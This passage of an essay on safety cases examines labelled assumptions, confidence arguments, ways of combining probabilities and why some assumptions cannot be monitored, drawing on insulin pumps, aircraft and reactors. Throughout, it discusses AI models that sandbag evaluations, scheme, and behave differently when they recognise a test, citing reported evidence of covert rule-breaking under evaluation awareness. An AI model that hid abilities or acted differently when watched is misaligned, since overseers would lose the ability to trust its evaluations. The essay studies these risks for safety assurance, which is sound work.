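Leaving the assumption unlabelled would be worse, though, because people can't challenge an assumption they haven't noticed. An outside reviewer may spot one that the authors never wrote down, but has to reconstruct the argument to do so and may not have time. SCSC makes a similar case for drawing safety arguments as diagrams. In its example, a diagram shows that the engineers built a main protection system to a stricter level than the backup. A reader can then ask whether those levels suit the hazards, and the authors may have to justify them. Haddon-Cave needed the engineers'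 records to say what proportion of the Nimrod's hazards remained open. The records did not protect the crew, but they let him show where the process had failed.

A trial by Barrett and colleagues gives some evidence that examining assumptions can change a decision beforehand. A team of four spent twelve weeks playing safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent to write its code. The team started from a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims.

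That case took the quality of Google DeepMind's internal oversight for granted, but RobotCorp could not assume that its own was as good. The two companies also meant different things by harm. The team took "severe" in the original to mean more than a billion dollars, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below ten million. The team eventually stopped trying to justify deployment and turned to the smaller decision of whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

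This is encouraging but weak evidence about labels. The team used several kinds of analysis together, so nobody can tell how much the labels contributed, and the people who designed the method also ran the trial. They devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands a case but did not try them on anyone. It is also much easier to change a decision when no customers are waiting, and nobody at RobotCorp had a product to ship.

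Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether the authors acknowledge a doubt in one place in a real safety case and neutralise it everywhere else. A reviewer can check this for the sandbagging entry by asking whether, without it, the developer would have released the same model to the same customers with the same safeguards. If so, the entry has so far changed nothing. This would be harder to overlook if nobody could approve a release until they had responded in writing to each entry that the safety argument depends on, provided that they were free to withhold approval.

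## Arguing for confidence, and putting numbers on it

A developer that labels "the model did not sandbag" as an assumption still has to persuade someone that it is probably true. The reasons for believing it go in the confidence argument, for which Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and colleagues set out a qualitative method in 2011. Other researchers have tried, with mixed results, to turn such reasons into a probability that the safety case is right.

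### A confidence argument for every link

Whenever engineers draw a line between two boxes in a safety argument, they assert that the connection holds. Hawkins and colleagues mark each of these lines with a small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point, and attach a confidence argument to it. The rectangle can sit on three kinds of line:

- On an inference, it stands for the assertion that the narrower claims, if true, are enough to establish the broader one.
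- On a piece of context or an assumption, it stands for the assertion that this is the right context and that it contains no serious flaws.
- On a piece of evidence, it stands for the assertion that the document is good enough to support the claim.

The top level of the insulin pump's argument has five assurance claim points. One covers the step from "the design controls every credible hazard" to "the pump is adequately safe". The rest cover context: the design documents, the list of hazards, the description of patients and places of use, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use".

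There are five more one level down, where the engineers consider overdoses. One concerns the definition they use to divide doses into those the patient commands and those the patient does not. Some modern pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and the definition may not make clear whether a dose triggered by an attacker counts as commanded. If the engineers working on each category assume that the other category covers such a dose, nobody deals with it.

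At each point, the author has to convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining assurance deficits, and that those deficits are too small to cause concern. The grounds are mostly facts about how people did the work. For a test report, they might include the test plan, the tools and how the team tracked software versions. These facts would clutter the safety argument, which Hawkins and colleagues restrict to claims about the pump itself.

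Showing that the author has found the deficits is probably the hardest of the three. A list of doubts, like a list of hazards, can include only what somebody thought of.

When a document is used as evidence, the method has authors argue separately that it is trustworthy and that it is appropriate for the claim. Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and they separate the two so that authors pay attention to both. This distinction is useful for capability tests, because a developer can show quite easily that it ran the tests properly and recorded the scores correctly, but sandbagging can make even accurately recorded scores inappropriate evidence for the claim.

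Writing a confidence argument for every line may be impractical in a large safety case, so authors can start with the lines that matter most for reducing risk. Hawkins and colleagues report that their early attempts produced shorter and clearer safety arguments, though this was their own experience with a method they invented.

### What "no reports" is worth

The pump's engineers give both permitted grounds for accepting the deficit left by possible patient tampering. They argue that counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, because patients are generally responsible and nobody has reported tampering. They also argue that the safety case is not very sensitive to tampering, because the pump's internal checks would very probably raise an alarm.

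The absence of reports is used here as a substitute for observing what patients do. Its value as evidence depends on how likely it would be if patients were tampering. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a way to measure this that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. It compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false.

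Suppose there would be no reports if no patient tampered with a pump. If tampering would lead to a report nine times in ten, then an absence of reports is ten times as likely without tampering as with it, which makes it good evidence that no one has tampered. If tampering would lead to a report only one time in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the absence of reports is very weak evidence. The engineers therefore need a rough estimate of how often people would notice and report tampering, which the pump example does not include. The rate could be low, because a patient who has altered a pump may prefer not to tell the manufacturer.

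The internal checks raise an alarm that makes tampering harder to miss, but both grounds for accepting the deficit then depend partly on those checks. If a patient finds an alteration that the checks miss, the pump raises no alarm and the manufacturer probably receives no report. The example therefore seems to contain the kind of shared deficit that Hawkins and colleagues warn against.

For sandbagging, the ratio could be very close to one, so updating on the absence of alarms would hardly change anyone's estimate.

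### How Assurance 2.0 assesses a case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby don't think a single number can express confidence in a safety case. In Assurance 2.0, their stricter method for building safety cases, reviewers check whether the argument is sound, look for defeaters, and judge the remaining doubts. The goal is a justification thorough enough to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

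Soundness is a yes-or-no judgment. As far as possible, each step above the evidence should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Safety-case writers often achieve this by adding a side-claim, such as a claim that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer deductive steps because a step that only suggests its conclusion contains an unstated doubt. The side-claim doesn't remove the doubt, but it gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

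Evidence cannot prove a claim in the same way, so reviewers judge whether it is weighty enough to treat the claim as true. Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For example, during the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These figures measured damage to aircraft that had survived, but the Air Force needed to know where damage was most likely to bring an aircraft down. Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit badly in the engine had mostly not come back, and recommended putting the armour where returning aircraft had fewer holes.

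A low score is a measurement, while the useful claim is that the model lacks the ability. Running more tests of the same kind does little to connect the two. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. After a hundred low scores, another low score is unsurprising whether the model is unable or unwilling to do the task.

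Anyone who doubts part of the case can record the doubt as a defeater. The affected claim then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that relies on it, up to the top of the argument. They stay unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater, fixes the problem or knowingly accepts the doubt. The number of refuted defeaters is a poor measure of diligence, because a team can raise it by inventing trivial ones.

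In their 2025 paper applying Assurance 2.0 to an AI safety case, Barrett and colleagues suggest recruiting people whose job is to break the argument. The team that wrote the case would try first, then colleagues who had not worked on it, and finally outsiders. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence partly cancel out. As an example, they cite an external review that found a missile defence system was at risk of launching inadvertently. One person involved thought it helped that the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

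Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining doubts by risk, which is the likelihood that the doubt is right multiplied by the harm that would follow. A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern and cannot stay in the case. A minor doubt is below the threshold but could exceed it in combination with others, so ten of a kind might be acceptable when a hundred would not. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when combined. Reviewers then ignore the accepted doubts when they judge whether the case is sound, so their conclusion may depend heavily on somebody's judgment that a doubt was small.

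This judgment is particularly difficult for the sandbagging assumption. The stakes are so high that a doubt about it could be minor only if the doubt were very unlikely to be right.

Barrett and colleagues ran into a related problem. Nobody could predict new kinds of cyberattack, so their example relied on monitoring to catch them, but it was uncertain whether monitoring would do so quickly enough. To accept that uncertainty, a reviewer would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody could yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may be better to argue that the system and its surroundings could withstand surprises.

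Bloomfield and Rushby raise a more basic difficulty for AI. Writing a safety case for an existing system requires discovering reasons why it is safe. They warn that this may be infeasible for machine learning systems, which lack the structure and design that could provide those reasons.

### Two ways to combine probabilities

Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to add numbers once they have judged a case sound. Someone estimates how likely each evidence-supported claim and each assumption is to be true, and the reviewers combine the estimates step by step up to the top claim.

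Suppose a claim depends on two narrower claims, and the reviewers are 95% confident in each. The product method multiplies 0.95 by 0.95 to get about 90.3%. This is correct if the two claims are independent, meaning that learning one was false would tell the reviewers nothing about the other. The sum-of-doubts method adds the two 5% doubts to get a confidence of at least 90%. This lower bound holds even if the claims are related, because the chance that at least one is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false.

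Multiplying the confidences and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% give similar results when the doubts are small. With five narrower claims and a side-claim, all at 99%, both methods give 94%. With all six at 90%, multiplying gives 53% and subtracting gives 40%.

A reasonable estimate does not always lie between the two results, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to. If the 5% doubt about one claim is the same doubt as the 5% about the other, both claims are true or false together, and confidence in the pair is 95%, which is higher than either method gives. The mistake would be harmless here because it would only make the reviewers too cautious.

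A greater problem is that confidence falls quickly in a large argument. Four inputs at 99% give 96% by the product method. Four results like that, used as inputs to the next level, give 85%, and two more levels give 52% and then 7%. The sum of doubts gives zero at the last of these levels. A thorough case with many claims can therefore score worse than a thin one that omits most of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this. They point out that smaller steps are often easier to justify, and allow reviewers to adjust the results by hand, which makes the figures more sensible but also more subjective. They note that modern aircraft have a much better safety record than such calculations would suggest. One reason may be that flight controls repeat their calculations many times a second and can correct a small error in the next few cycles. For these reasons they put little weight on the final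 figure, though they show how confidence above about 90% can feed into a conservative bound on the chance of failure. They mainly want reviewers to use the numbers to compare versions of a case and find its weak parts.

### Seven components of a cyber-misuse argument

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small part of their inability argument about cyber misuse. The claim that the AI system posed no risk of new kinds of attack depended partly on a claim that the developer could detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. They split the week into three stages:

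- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the main safety claim is false.

Each stage has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, for instance that a test of the emergency shutdown was realistic. A further side-claim is that the stages follow each other without delay. That makes seven components to estimate. The details are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues do not present the argument as strong.

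They first assigned illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence for the three stages, and gave values to the side-claims as well. The product method gave an overall confidence of about 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gave zero, because the doubts added up to more than 100%. They then worked backwards to find how confident a reviewer would need to be in each of the seven components, if all were equally well supported, to reach 95% overall.

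| Method | Calculation | Confidence needed in each component |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 5% of doubt shared among seven components is about 0.71% each | 99.29% |
| Product | 0.95 to the power 1/7 is 0.9927 | 99.27% |

By either method, the reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. If the reviewer were only 95% confident in one component, they would have to be certain of the other six.

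It is hard to be 99.3% confident that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. A successful drill shows that staff know how to switch it off, but a reviewer also has to predict whether executives would follow the protocol when it cost them money. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater on this point. They add that the whole safety case is much larger than this fragment, and that 95% may be too low for the most serious harms.

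The 99.3% figure, however, depends on the structure of the argument. Only the product method needs the stages to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume it. The stages are probably related, since the same budget and staff may support all of them. In the extreme case where all seven components shared a single doubt, 95% confidence in each would be enough. A developer could also increase confidence in a claim by finding several different kinds of support for it. The calculation is still a useful warning that a long chain of "very likely" claims may not make the conclusion very likely.

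### Language models as a panel of experts

These calculations usually rely on people's estimates, which can differ widely. A traditional remedy is the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of what the others said, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tried it with language models in place of the experts, hoping to make the results easier to reproduce.

Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and turned up the randomness setting to get more varied answers. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough together. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose estimates changed least between rounds.

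They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened, even though the humans' final forecasts sometimes drew on more than six months of additional news. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. Somebody who knows that 40% of such questions resolve "yes" could answer 40% every time and be well calibrated. The panel did tend to give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

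Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber-misuse argument. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the concern that developers have reasons to avoid shutting a system down. It put the eighth at 19%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points across ten runs. This was the concern that models might scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to bring out their abilities, which is close to the worry about sandbagging.

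The small spread shows that the panel's answers are repeatable, but not that they are right. The 50 copies have the same training despite their different job titles, so they can all agree on the same wrong answer. The Metaculus test can't show that the panel is right here either, because those questions had known answers. We may never learn whether a particular model was scheming, so there may be no record to check these forecasts against.

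Even on ordinary questions, some of the panel's largest disagreements with the humans concerned fast-moving political and organisational events that the model had no information about. Disagreement within the panel also tended to be greater on questions the panel got wrong, although the evidence for this was borderline. Barrett and colleagues recommend combining models with human experts and describe their confidence in the method as preliminary.

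If a safety case depended on the model not scheming, and the chance that it was scheming really were 19%, confidence in the main claim could not exceed 81%, even with perfect evidence for everything else.

### When two arguments share an assumption

An obvious way to reduce doubt about a claim is to find a second argument for it. Suppose a developer has two arguments that its model cannot help attackers, one from automated tests and one from human experts who tried to get help from it. Each leaves a 5% doubt. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, which is one-twentieth of the doubt left by either argument alone.

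But both arguments assume that the model tried its best. Suppose this shared assumption accounts for two of the five percentage points of doubt in each argument. Then there is a 2% chance that both arguments fail because the assumption is false. In the other 98% of cases, each argument has about a 3.1% chance of failing for its own reasons, so both fail about 0.1% of the time. The total chance that both fail is about 2.1%, more than eight times the figure for independent arguments.

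| Number of arguments, each with 5% doubt | Doubt left if independent | Doubt left if two points are shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

Further sets of tests that relied on the same assumption would hardly help, because the doubt can never fall below the shared 2%. An argument that did not depend on the model's cooperation would reduce the doubt much more, such as an argument that the model is too small to have learned the skills an attacker needs. If that argument also had a 5% doubt, unrelated to the rest, adding it to the first two would reduce the total from 2.1% to about 0.1%.

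The difficulty is that the developer has to guess the size of the shared part. A developer that overlooks the shared assumption will multiply the two doubts as if they were independent and report 0.25%. This error is more dangerous than overlooking a connection between two claims that are both necessary, because here it makes the case look stronger than it is.

### The NASA review

People began proposing ways to calculate confidence in safety arguments in the 1990s. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelieving a claim from not knowing whether it is true. One used weighted averages.

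They first tried to reproduce each proposal's own example, so that nobody could say they had misunderstood the method. Then they looked for a case, usually a variation on that example, in which the method gave an implausible answer. They found at least one for nine of the twelve proposals, though Bloomfield and Rushby say the review found them for all twelve. Ten of the proposals came with no empirical assessment.

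A reasonable-looking formula for confidence can give the wrong answer. In one technique that Graydon and Holloway describe, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. With equal weights, complete confidence in the proof and none in the specification would give 50% confidence in the computation, even though a flawless proof that software meets the wrong specification gives no reason to think the software is safe.

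A counterexample of this sort shows that a method can't be trusted in every case. The method might still do better than unaided judgment on average, but Graydon and Holloway point out that only controlled experiments or historical studies could show this. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone should recommend them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. Many practitioners appear to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively.

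Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the earlier methods used one calculation to judge both whether an argument made sense and how much confidence it deserved. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers check the logic first and calculate only if the argument passes. This is a good answer to the averaging example, since a reviewer would have rejected the argument on finding that the specification had no support. But the twelve techniques did not include Assurance 2.0, and in the 2024 revision of their report Bloomfield and Rushby still only intended to try it on the NASA examples. Checking the logic also would not prevent a reviewer from starting with bad estimates.

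A more modest defence is that estimating exposes weak points even if nobody believes the final number. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get credible figures but thought the attempt could improve a safety case. In their cyber example, anyone who has to put a number on "offline within one day" must think about whether the executives would really do it. The 60% for monitoring also stands out as the place to start work. For this purpose the figures need only be in roughly the right order. Barrett and colleagues suggest using such estimates to decide which doubts to investigate first, beginning with those that are likely to be right and easy to check.

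I find this defence convincing for doubts that somebody can investigate.

It is weaker for sandbagging, which might come near the top of the list but has no easy check. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that what an evaluator signs at the end of a review should include a statement of what evidence could disprove the case. An evaluator could easily write this for the monitoring claim, since a new kind of attack that went unnoticed for a week would disprove it. For sandbagging, an evaluator would struggle to name any such evidence that ordinary use of the model would reveal.

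## Why some assumptions cannot be tested in operation

An assumption is unmonitorable if no measurement available in operation would reliably show whether it is true. Many other assumptions could be monitored, but nobody has set up the measurement.

Suppose an insulin pump's manufacturer assumes that patients change the needle every three days but collects no data on it. The manufacturer could monitor this assumption by paying for a feature that records each change. Extra logging of that kind would not settle whether an AI model sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately underperformed on an evaluation.

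An assumption that is merely expensive to monitor can be mislabelled as unmonitorable, which gives people an excuse not to check it. One way to tell the difference is to ask an engineer what reading they would expect if the assumption were true, and what reading if it were false. If the engineer can describe two different readings that somebody could actually take, the assumption can be monitored, even if nobody is monitoring it now.

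### What a monitor can settle

Computer scientists study a formal version of this problem in runtime verification, where a program called a monitor checks another program against a stated property as that program runs. The monitor has only a finite record of a run that may continue indefinitely. It outputs "true" if the property is certain to hold whatever happens next, "false" if it is certain to fail, and "?" otherwise.

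A single overdose would disprove the claim that a pump never delivers more than ten units in an hour, but no operating record can prove it, because an overdose could still happen in the next hour. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) note in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that this is generally true of claims that bad things never happen.

"Every alarm eventually gets a response" is even harder to test. An unanswered alarm may still get a response later, and somebody may ignore a future alarm, so the monitor outputs "?" forever. If the property sets a deadline, such as five minutes, a single late response shows that it is false.

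Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a property monitorable after a given record if some continuation of that record would settle whether the property holds. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) gives two ways to extend this definition to the property as a whole. On the lenient reading, a property is monitorable if a verdict is still possible after at least one finite record. On the strict reading, a verdict must still be possible after every finite record, so a property is unmonitorable if any record has no continuation that would settle it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls such a record an "ugly prefix".

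One of its examples is a property that holds if a signal appears at the second step or appears infinitely often. If the signal appears at the second step, the monitor can output "true" and stop. If it doesn't, the property holds only if the signal appears infinitely often, which no finite record can confirm or rule out. The property is therefore monitorable on the lenient reading but not on the strict one.

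Aceto and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of monitorability, and they rank properties by how much a monitor can guarantee. They argue that a monitor is worth having only if it can reach a verdict in at least one possible run. An alarm that worked in one scenario out of thousands would meet that requirement, so a safety case needs a stronger one.

In these examples the monitor sees every relevant event and the difficulty is the endless future. With sandbagging, the event itself is hidden. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, covers this situation with a system that emits a steady signal. An observer can see the signal but not the error. He compares four versions:

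| What the observer sees if the error occurs | Whether the observer can learn of it |
|---|---|
| The signal changes permanently two steps later | Yes, after a fixed delay |
| The signal continues exactly as before | No |
| The signal drops out at the moment of the error, then resumes | Yes, at once |
| The signal continues for an unpredictable time, then changes permanently | Yes, eventually, but with no limit on the delay |

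An assumption cannot be monitored if runs look the same with and without the error, as in the version where the signal never changes. In the version with the dropout, the error produces no signal of its own, but an observer who knows when to expect the usual signal can detect the error from its absence.

Bollig requires the observer to be certain that the error occurred. Safety engineers can use weaker evidence, such as a reading that is much more likely if the assumption is false than if it is true. Some assumptions would therefore be worth monitoring even though they fail his test.

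The rest of this section describes five reasons why operating a system may not test an assumption. They are separated for clarity, but several can apply to the same assumption.

### Events too rare to count

Aviation regulators require failures that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of all aircraft of that type. Official guidance translates this into a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour (Rushby, 2017, *Assurance and Assurance Cases*). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

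A short calculation shows how much failure-free operation it would take to support a claim like this. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials would all pass without failure less than one time in twenty, so *n* failure-free trials support a failure rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

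A thousand failure-free trials therefore support a failure rate below about 0.3%. The rule works for hours as well as trials, so demonstrating a rate below one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying without a break would take about 340,000 years to accumulate them, and a thousand aircraft would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA in 1993. They considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they tested a single unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 units.

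Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing. For this observer, there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 hours without failing, but only a 10% chance that it will run for another 9,000. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have seen a billion already.

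An observer who is already confident before a test can reach a stronger conclusion, but that confidence has to come from somewhere other than the test. In one example, engineers want a system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but are willing to test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe it has that chance before they start testing.

Engineers might hope to avoid the problem by building three versions of the software and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate that engineers can test for in a reasonable time. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours.

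But the calculation now depends on the versions failing independently, which is just as hard to test. If they failed together once in ten million hours, engineers would need more than a thousand years of testing to have a reasonable chance of seeing it happen. John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied a case where failures were common enough to count. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

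Airliners nevertheless have an excellent safety record. Rushby's explanation is that, before certification, regulators need confidence only in the first few months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a serious failure, they support confidence in the next few months with a larger fleet. The argument holds only if there is good reason to be at least 90% confident that the design has no dangerous faults, and if the clean record is at least a tenth as long as the whole period the regulator wants to cover.

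Airlines also report incidents promptly, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet. Rushby cites a statistical model by Peter Bishop, of City University and Adelard, in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can show the rate of unsafe failures is below some limit, but not a limit low enough for avionics. This staged approach works only if people notice the failures.

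### What the rule takes for granted

The 3/*n* rule also holds only if people notice every failure. If they notice each failure with probability *d*, the chance that a trial produces a noticed failure is *p* × *d*, so *n* trials with no reported failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Share of failures noticed | Failure rate supported by a million uses with no reports |
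|---|---|
| All | Below 3 in a million |
| One in 100 | Below 3 in 10,000 |
| One in 10,000 | Below 3 in 100 |
| None | No limit |

A popular AI model can accumulate a million uses far more quickly than an airliner can accumulate a million flights, so the number of trials may be less of a problem than the share of failures that anyone would notice. If a model has hidden an ability and continues to hide it, even a billion uneventful conversations do not establish any limit on what it can do.

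The trials must also resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on where it is used, and that the reliability of operating systems varies greatly between sites. In 1993 they knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A million doses delivered without failure in hospital wards would therefore not support a claim about home use without a separate reason to think the two environments were similar enough.

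### Harm that appears too late

Even a common event can escape detection until it is too late to prevent most of the harm. Suppose a plastic in the insulin pump slowly releases a chemical that makes many patients ill after twenty years. Doctors might easily recognise the illness, but if the manufacturer supplied the pump to 10,000 new patients a year, about 200,000 people would have used it before the first cases appeared.

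In Bollig's version with an unpredictable delay, every error eventually changes the signal the observer sees, but the change could take longer than any waiting period the observer chooses. A first year without observed harm is stronger evidence of safety if every harmful effect must appear within six months than if it could take decades.

If engineers know the longest possible delay, they can give the pump to a small group, wait that long, and then expand its use. Few companies would do this with a twenty-year delay, because the pump would be obsolete before the trial ended. A shorter test can sometimes help, such as measuring how much of the chemical enters the blood. The manufacturer would then be monitoring an indirect signal and would need evidence that it predicts the illness.

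### Conditions that have not occurred

A nuclear reactor's safety case may assume that the protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, would work during a severe earthquake. If no severe earthquake occurs, normal operation never tests that assumption, however long the reactor runs.

Engineers state the requirement for a protection system as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called on to act. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives the required probability for a reactor proposed for Britain as no worse than one in a billion. For Sizewell B, twenty years earlier, the figure was one in ten million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets even the Sizewell figure would take about 30 million demands without a failure, and no operator would want that many because each demand is a reactor emergency.

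Simulated demands can supply some of the evidence that operation cannot. Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible since their original paper. The main doubts may then shift to the test equipment and the software that decides whether each result was correct. For example, simulating a million earthquakes is of little use if the simulator leaves out how real earthquakes damage cables.

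Simulation works best for conditions that engineers can describe, so it helps least with a change nobody foresaw, such as a new kind of equipment connected to the reactor years after the test. If the change happens, operation may test the assumption, but the people relying on the protection system will already be exposed to the result.

### Gaps in the analysis itself

The standard example is the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. Rushby writes that assurance must establish that engineers have analysed the hazards "completely and effectively". This is demanding because, as with the pump's hazard log, no length of service without injuries can confirm it.

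This assumption cannot be monitored reliably, even though a single injury could refute it. To set up a safety performance indicator, an engineer has to choose a quantity and a threshold, and nobody can choose a quantity for a hazard they have not thought of. The manufacturer can ask patients to report anything unusual, but a patient may attribute an injury to their diabetes and never mention the pump.

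A monitor based on the same analysis may have the same gaps. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in models that calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. Engineers often derive such a model directly from the design, so it typically assumes that the software moves from one module to the next as the designer planned. The model then leaves out some of the errors that matter most, including omissions from the specification.

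A good track record provides limited reassurance. For a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of success next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if the observer starts with no opinion. If a team's last eight hazard lists had all been complete, the chance that the ninth is complete would be 90%. But at best the team knows that nobody has found a hazard missing from those lists yet, which doesn't show that they were complete.

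In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told a workshop that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong". He did not attribute this to dishonesty. A regulator should therefore allow for the possibility that an analysis has missed something, even when all its calculations are correct.

### Systems that behave differently when observed

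People rely on tests because they expect a system to behave in use as it did in the test. Unlike an ordinary insulin pump, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness affected behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they reasoned that they were in a test, and more when they reasoned that they were not.

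The rise is large, but it comes from a single run and does not show how quickly awareness is growing in other models. The measure is also imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, or may mention the possibility without changing its behaviour.

Test awareness affects the 3/*n* rule mostly when it goes unrecorded. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests, mentions being tested in 206 of them, and is truly unaware in the rest. Throwing out the 206 leaves 794 clean trials, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate only slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.38%. If the model silently recognised all 1,000 tests, however, none would be a fair sample of its behaviour in use. The tests that models recognise may also be those about the most serious harms, in which case throwing them out would remove the most important trials.

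The final release is another chance to observe how the model behaves, but this helps only if someone can tell good behaviour from bad in the records, which is hard to do for sandbagging.

Computer scientists who work on privacy consider the same situation desirable. They call a system opaque if an observer can never learn that a secret event has occurred, which also means that no monitor can detect the event. Bollig's example of an opaque system has the same pattern as his undetectable error, with "secret" in place of "error".

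### Whether better tools could change this

An assumption is unmonitorable only for the people and tools observing the system. In the case of Bollig's undetectable error, the observer cannot see the error in the signal, but would know of it at once with a second instrument that registered it directly, even though the system itself had not changed.

For AI, the second instrument might be interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. If researchers could identify an internal pattern that occurs when a model sandbags, or deliberately holds back, a developer could look for it during tests and in use. The developer would then have evidence for or against the assumption that the model did not sandbag.

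Such a tool could be useful even if it were imperfect. If it flagged 80% of sandbagging models and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones, it would leave 20% of sandbagging models and 90% of honest ones unflagged. An honest model would therefore be 4.5 times as likely as a sandbagging one to go unflagged. Someone who initially saw a 5% chance that a model was sandbagging would lower that estimate to about 1.2% if the tool did not flag it.

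It is hard to find out whether the 80% is right. Researchers can train models to underperform on purpose and count how many the tool catches, because they know which models are underperforming. They then have to assume that a model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it would show the same internal pattern, though they may never have observed such a model. This assumption is probably easier to investigate than the original one, since researchers can at least vary how they train the models and see whether the tool still works. A safety case that used the tool would still have to include the assumption.

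Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limits on what engineers can show about software are not permanent, and that they shift as technology changes and experience accumulates. Cheaper computing let engineers run more trials but left them with doubts about their test equipment. Reading a system's internals could similarly ease the problem of hidden behaviour but leave developers with doubts about the reading.

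Better instruments would help less with some other causes. They might reveal tissue damage from the pump's plastic long before a patient fell ill, but they would do little to show whether the hazard list is complete, because somebody still has to decide what to measure.

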